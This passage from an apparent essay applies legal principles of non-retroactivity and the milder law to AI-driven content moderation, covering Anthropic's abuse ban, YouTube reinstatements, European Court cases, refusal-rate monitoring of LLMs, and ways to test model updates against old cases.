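On October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The ban took effect on November 12, giving users 35 days' notice, more than twice the minimum the EU regulation guarantees sellers. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), the ban applies only in extreme cases and doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or research.

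The rule is clearly prospective, but it is less clear that it is precise. People mostly agree on what counts as cruelty to a dog because they can see what hurts it. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, so a user can't rely on signs of suffering and has to guess which behaviour the company has in mind. The enforcer also has to judge the user's purpose to apply the word "needless".

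The exclusions make up for much of this. They protect a novelist writing a torture scene and someone who swears at Claude after losing an afternoon's work. Someone who torments a chatbot for months for fun could hardly claim to be surprised by a ban. The rule is probably clear enough to meet the European Court's standard for criminal statutes. It is less clear whether the rule covers a programmer who insults Claude for an hour every evening because it keeps breaking his code, or an amateur who threatens it to see what happens and calls this research. A warning before any ban would tell these people that their conduct could get them banned.

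The word "sustained" also raises a problem of timing. If a user was abusive every day in October and sent one cruel message on November 13, Anthropic could find sustained abuse only by counting messages from before the ban. The European Court considered a similar question in *Rohlena v. the Czech Republic* (2015), where a man had abused his wife both before and after domestic abuse became a separate offence. The Court let the conviction cover the whole period, partly because the earlier assaults were already crimes when he committed them. That reasoning wouldn't justify counting the October messages if no rule forbade them at the time.

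### When the new rule is milder

Non-retroactivity has a companion norm called *lex mitior* ("the milder law"). If an authority reduces a penalty or stops forbidding an act, people who acted under the harsher rule should benefit. The 1966 covenant on civil and political rights expressly requires this for penalties. The European Court read the same right into Article 7 in *Scoppola v. Italy (No. 2)* in 2009, holding that a defendant should get the mildest of the laws in force between the crime and the final judgment. The Platform-to-Business Regulation has a similar asymmetry, since Article 8 allows retroactive changes that benefit the seller.

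The two norms rest on different reasons. A harsher rule can't fairly apply to earlier acts because nobody could have obeyed it. But a person who broke the old rule had notice of it and could have obeyed it. The argument for releasing him is that the authority no longer believes his conduct deserves the penalty, so it has little reason to keep imposing it.

YouTube has partly followed this norm. It banned creators for repeatedly breaking its rules on COVID-19 and election misinformation, and later retired those rules. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that these creators would get a chance to return. The next month YouTube began a pilot in which banned creators can request a new channel a year after losing the old one.

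This goes further than the Strasbourg court's rule in one respect, because that rule covers only changes made before the final judgment, and many of these bans were years old. But the remedy is weaker. A creator who had 200,000 subscribers starts again with none, and YouTube decides whether to approve the request, whereas *lex mitior* would give the creator a right to the milder rule.

An authority may drop a rule because circumstances have changed, while still believing the rule was right at the time. Suppose a marketplace bans the sale of face masks at ten times the normal price during a shortage, and drops the rule when the shortage ends. It would still condemn such profiteering in another shortage, so it can reasonably keep its sanction on a seller who broke the rule. YouTube's COVID-19 rules are a mixed case. A creator banned for a claim that health authorities later accepted has a strong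 case for return. One who broke a rule that made sense only in an emergency has a weaker case, though a permanent ban may still be disproportionate.

### A new reading of the same words

If the marketplace's rule has always been "no dangerous goods" but only the new model applies it to kitchen knives, the chef is in much the same position as if the rule had been rewritten. He is worse off in one way, because a careful seller can notice a rewritten rule but couldn't discover this change by rereading the rule.

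The European Court of Human Rights has treated a new reading of an unchanged statute as retroactive punishment. In *Del Río Prada v. Spain* (2013), a prisoner was due for release in 2008 after deductions for work she had done in prison. Spain's Supreme Court had adopted a new way of calculating the deductions in 2006, which moved her release to 2017. The European Court found a violation of Article 7 because she couldn't have foreseen the new method when she was convicted.

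The European Court of Human Rights allows new readings of a law if they are reasonably foreseeable. In 1995 it accepted that Britain could convict two men of raping or attempting to rape their wives, even though English law had traditionally exempted husbands. Judges had been narrowing the exemption for years, and the court thought its end was reasonably foreseeable. A marketplace that had let people sell thousands of kitchen knives couldn't claim that its new reading of "dangerous" was foreseeable. The French and EU rulings against self-revising algorithms would stop public authorities from letting software make such a change by itself.

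Outsiders can sometimes detect a change of this kind by repeatedly sending a model the same material. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, did this through the summer of 2025 with 3,121 passages from Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text and recorded refusals. They also sent the passages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that flags harmful text.

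Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 per cent. Some differences matched what OpenAI had announced, such as GPT-5 refusing less than GPT-4.1. Others were unannounced. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel in August, and GPT-5 began refusing material about abortion pills in early September. Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion pills at about the same time, but Dai and colleagues don't claim to have shown that one caused the other.

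The passages fall into 52 categories, averaging about 60 passages each. Five extra refusals in an average category would raise its rate by about eight percentage points, so a large jump may come from only a few refusals. Another limitation is that the study measured what models produced, not sanctions on people. A refusal from GPT-5 denies the user an answer but doesn't take away their account, as a ban by an AI enforcer would.

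Repeating the same tests over time is still useful for AI enforcement because a platform may rent its model from another company. If the supplier adjusts the model, the platform's criteria can change without anybody at the platform deciding to change them. A platform that runs the same test cases every week would notice the change. A banned user can't run such a test because he has only his own case.

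### Old violations that a better model finds

The hardest case is a rule that stays the same while detection improves. If the marketplace always banned blades over 10 centimetres, the chef's knife broke the rule in March, and the seller could have measured it. Non-retroactivity protects people from new rules, not new evidence. Courts can convict people of old murders using DNA tests that didn't exist at the time of the crime without applying the law retroactively. Better detection alone therefore doesn't violate the principle of legality.

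Companies probably rarely punish past conduct openly under a new reading of a rule, because they can easily describe the new reading as better detection. Robodebt calculated income in a way the law didn't allow, though it looked like a better way to find old overpayments. Harassment is harder to check than the length of a blade. When a new model flags 30 per cent more "harassment" in old posts, it may be detecting insults that the old model missed, or it may be counting rude jokes that everyone used to treat as allowed. To find out, the platform has to show the newly flagged posts to people who know the published rule but not how the model classified them.

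It can be unfair to punish even a real violation late. If a reviewer looked at the chef's listing in March and approved it, the marketplace in effect told him that the knife was allowed. Fuller's argument about justified expectations then applies in his favor, unless he got the approval by lying about the blade. Context also disappears over time. An apparent threat in a four-year-old comment may have been a line from a film that everyone in the conversation had just seen.

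Applying a new model to old posts can also defeat the purpose of graduated penalties, which is to give people a chance to improve. Suppose a man posted 12 mildly insulting jokes over six years, and a new model finds them all in one night. On a platform that closes accounts at ten strikes, he goes from a clean record to a permanent ban without a warning. If the old model had caught the first joke, he might never have posted the other 11. In the case of the Instagram user who threatened a journalist, the Oversight Board similarly found that Meta's delays had been unfair to him as well as to her, since earlier action would have given him more opportunities to correct his behaviour.

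According to the Oversight Board, Meta usually gives no strike if the post is more than 90 days old when it finds the violation. For more serious violations the limit is four years, and strikes expire after one year. If the man posted only one of his 12 jokes in the past 90 days, he would get one strike, which usually means a warning, though Meta could still delete the other 11. Criminal law has similar time limits, which are also usually longer for serious offences.

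An age limit also caps the harm to people when nobody can tell whether the model has improved or now interprets the rule differently. It isn't complete protection, since Meta can still close an account over a single egregious violation. Platforms could also count everything a rescan finds in one person's old posts as a single strike.

### Testing an update on old cases

A platform that wants to respect non-retroactivity has to know what changed and when. It would start by recording, for every sanction, the date of the act and the versions of the published rule, internal instructions, model and threshold that produced the decision. This extends Palla and colleagues' advice to log changes to prompts. The platform could also state the version of the rule in the letter to the user.

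Next, it would set aside a fixed collection of old cases and run both the current system and the proposed one on them before each update. Suppose the invented marketplace uses 10,000 reported listings and gets these results:

| | New system finds a violation | New system finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Old system finds a violation | 1,850 | 150 |
| Old system finds none | 250 | 7,750 |

The old system found 2,000 violations and the new one finds 2,100, but 400 sellers in this collection would get a different verdict. Comparing only the totals would hide most of these changes. Some of them may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently twice. To estimate how many, the marketplace runs the old system again. If 60 verdicts change between its two runs, most of the 400 changes come from the update.

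Then people look at the 250 listings that only the new system flags. They see the listing and the published rule, but not the verdicts. Say they agree that 160 broke the rule, that 50 did not, and they can't agree about the remaining 40. The 160 are better detection and the 50 are false positives. The 40 are cases that the published rule doesn't settle, so the new model is supplying a reading of its own. If the marketplace judges 500,000 reported listings a month and the collection is representative, that comes to

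40 ÷ 10,000 × 500,000 = 2,000 listings a month.

Before the update, the marketplace should decide what the rule should mean in those cases, rewrite it, and announce when the new wording takes effect. It should also check the 150 listings that only the old system flags. If the reviewers think 110 of them did not break the rule, the marketplace probably has to lift sanctions on many sellers. Those sellers never broke the rule, so they don't need *lex mitior*.

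Once the new system is running, the marketplace still has to judge acts from before the starting date. A simple policy is to sanction an old act only if both systems find a violation, which in the test would leave 1,850 sanctions. This protects sellers from stricter new readings and gives them the benefit of milder ones, but the 160 real violations would go unpunished. If some are serious, a human reviewer can decide them under the old text, subject to an age limit like Meta's.

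Running two systems on old cases is cheap when each verdict costs a penny or two. Keeping the old system available is harder, especially if a supplier withdraws the model. The marketplace could then rely on its stored verdicts and on reviewers who apply the old rule. The fixed collection also needs fresh cases every few months because sellers find new things to sell.

### Precedents that a platform can edit

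A change of policy is easier to separate from a change of model if the policy is stored outside the model. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a moderation system built this way at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. CaseLaw keeps its policy in a library of decided cases. The researchers train a model to summarise posts and then freeze it, so only the library changes when the policy does.

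When someone posts a video, for example, the frozen model extracts its topic, its main claim and the phrases most likely to matter. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each case has its own similarity threshold and votes only if the new post reaches it. The post gets the label with the most votes. If no case votes, the post goes to a human.

Suppose five precedents in the library are similar enough to a post to count, and three are labeled "violation" and two "safe". The post is a violation by three votes to two. If the policy team later relabels two of the three violations as safe, an identical post is then safe by four votes to one. Nobody has to retrain a model or rewrite a prompt, and anyone with access to the library can find the two edits that changed the verdict.

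Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which they labelled under an earlier and a later policy. The two labels differed for 10,000 posts. One in five is not typical, because they chose the posts to test adaptation, but it shows how many verdicts a policy change alone can affect. Under both policies, CaseLaw did better than the prompting and retraining methods they compared it with.

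The most useful feature for non-retroactivity is that a platform could save a dated copy of the library and judge each post by the copy in force when the user published it. If a later copy produced a different verdict, the cause would have to be an edited, added or removed case or a changed threshold, not an unannounced change in what the model had learned. However, Lu and colleagues designed CaseLaw to make policy changes easy, and a platform that can change its policy by editing a few labels may do so more often and tell users less.

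Like all reasoning from similar cases, the design can also count a post as a violation because it resembles offending posts in ways that shouldn't matter. In the Bluesky test, models given the most similar labelled posts flagged many more harmless ones. CaseLaw's thresholds are meant to prevent this by excluding loosely similar cases from the vote, but it can still happen. Auditors can read the reason stored for each old decision, but those reasons don't affect the vote or explain why the new post is like the earlier ones.

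Users would also need to see the precedents. Few people would read 40,000 cases, and publishing them all could expose the people who wrote the posts. A platform could instead publish a few hundred anonymised examples near the boundaries of each rule, and announce when it changes the label on one.
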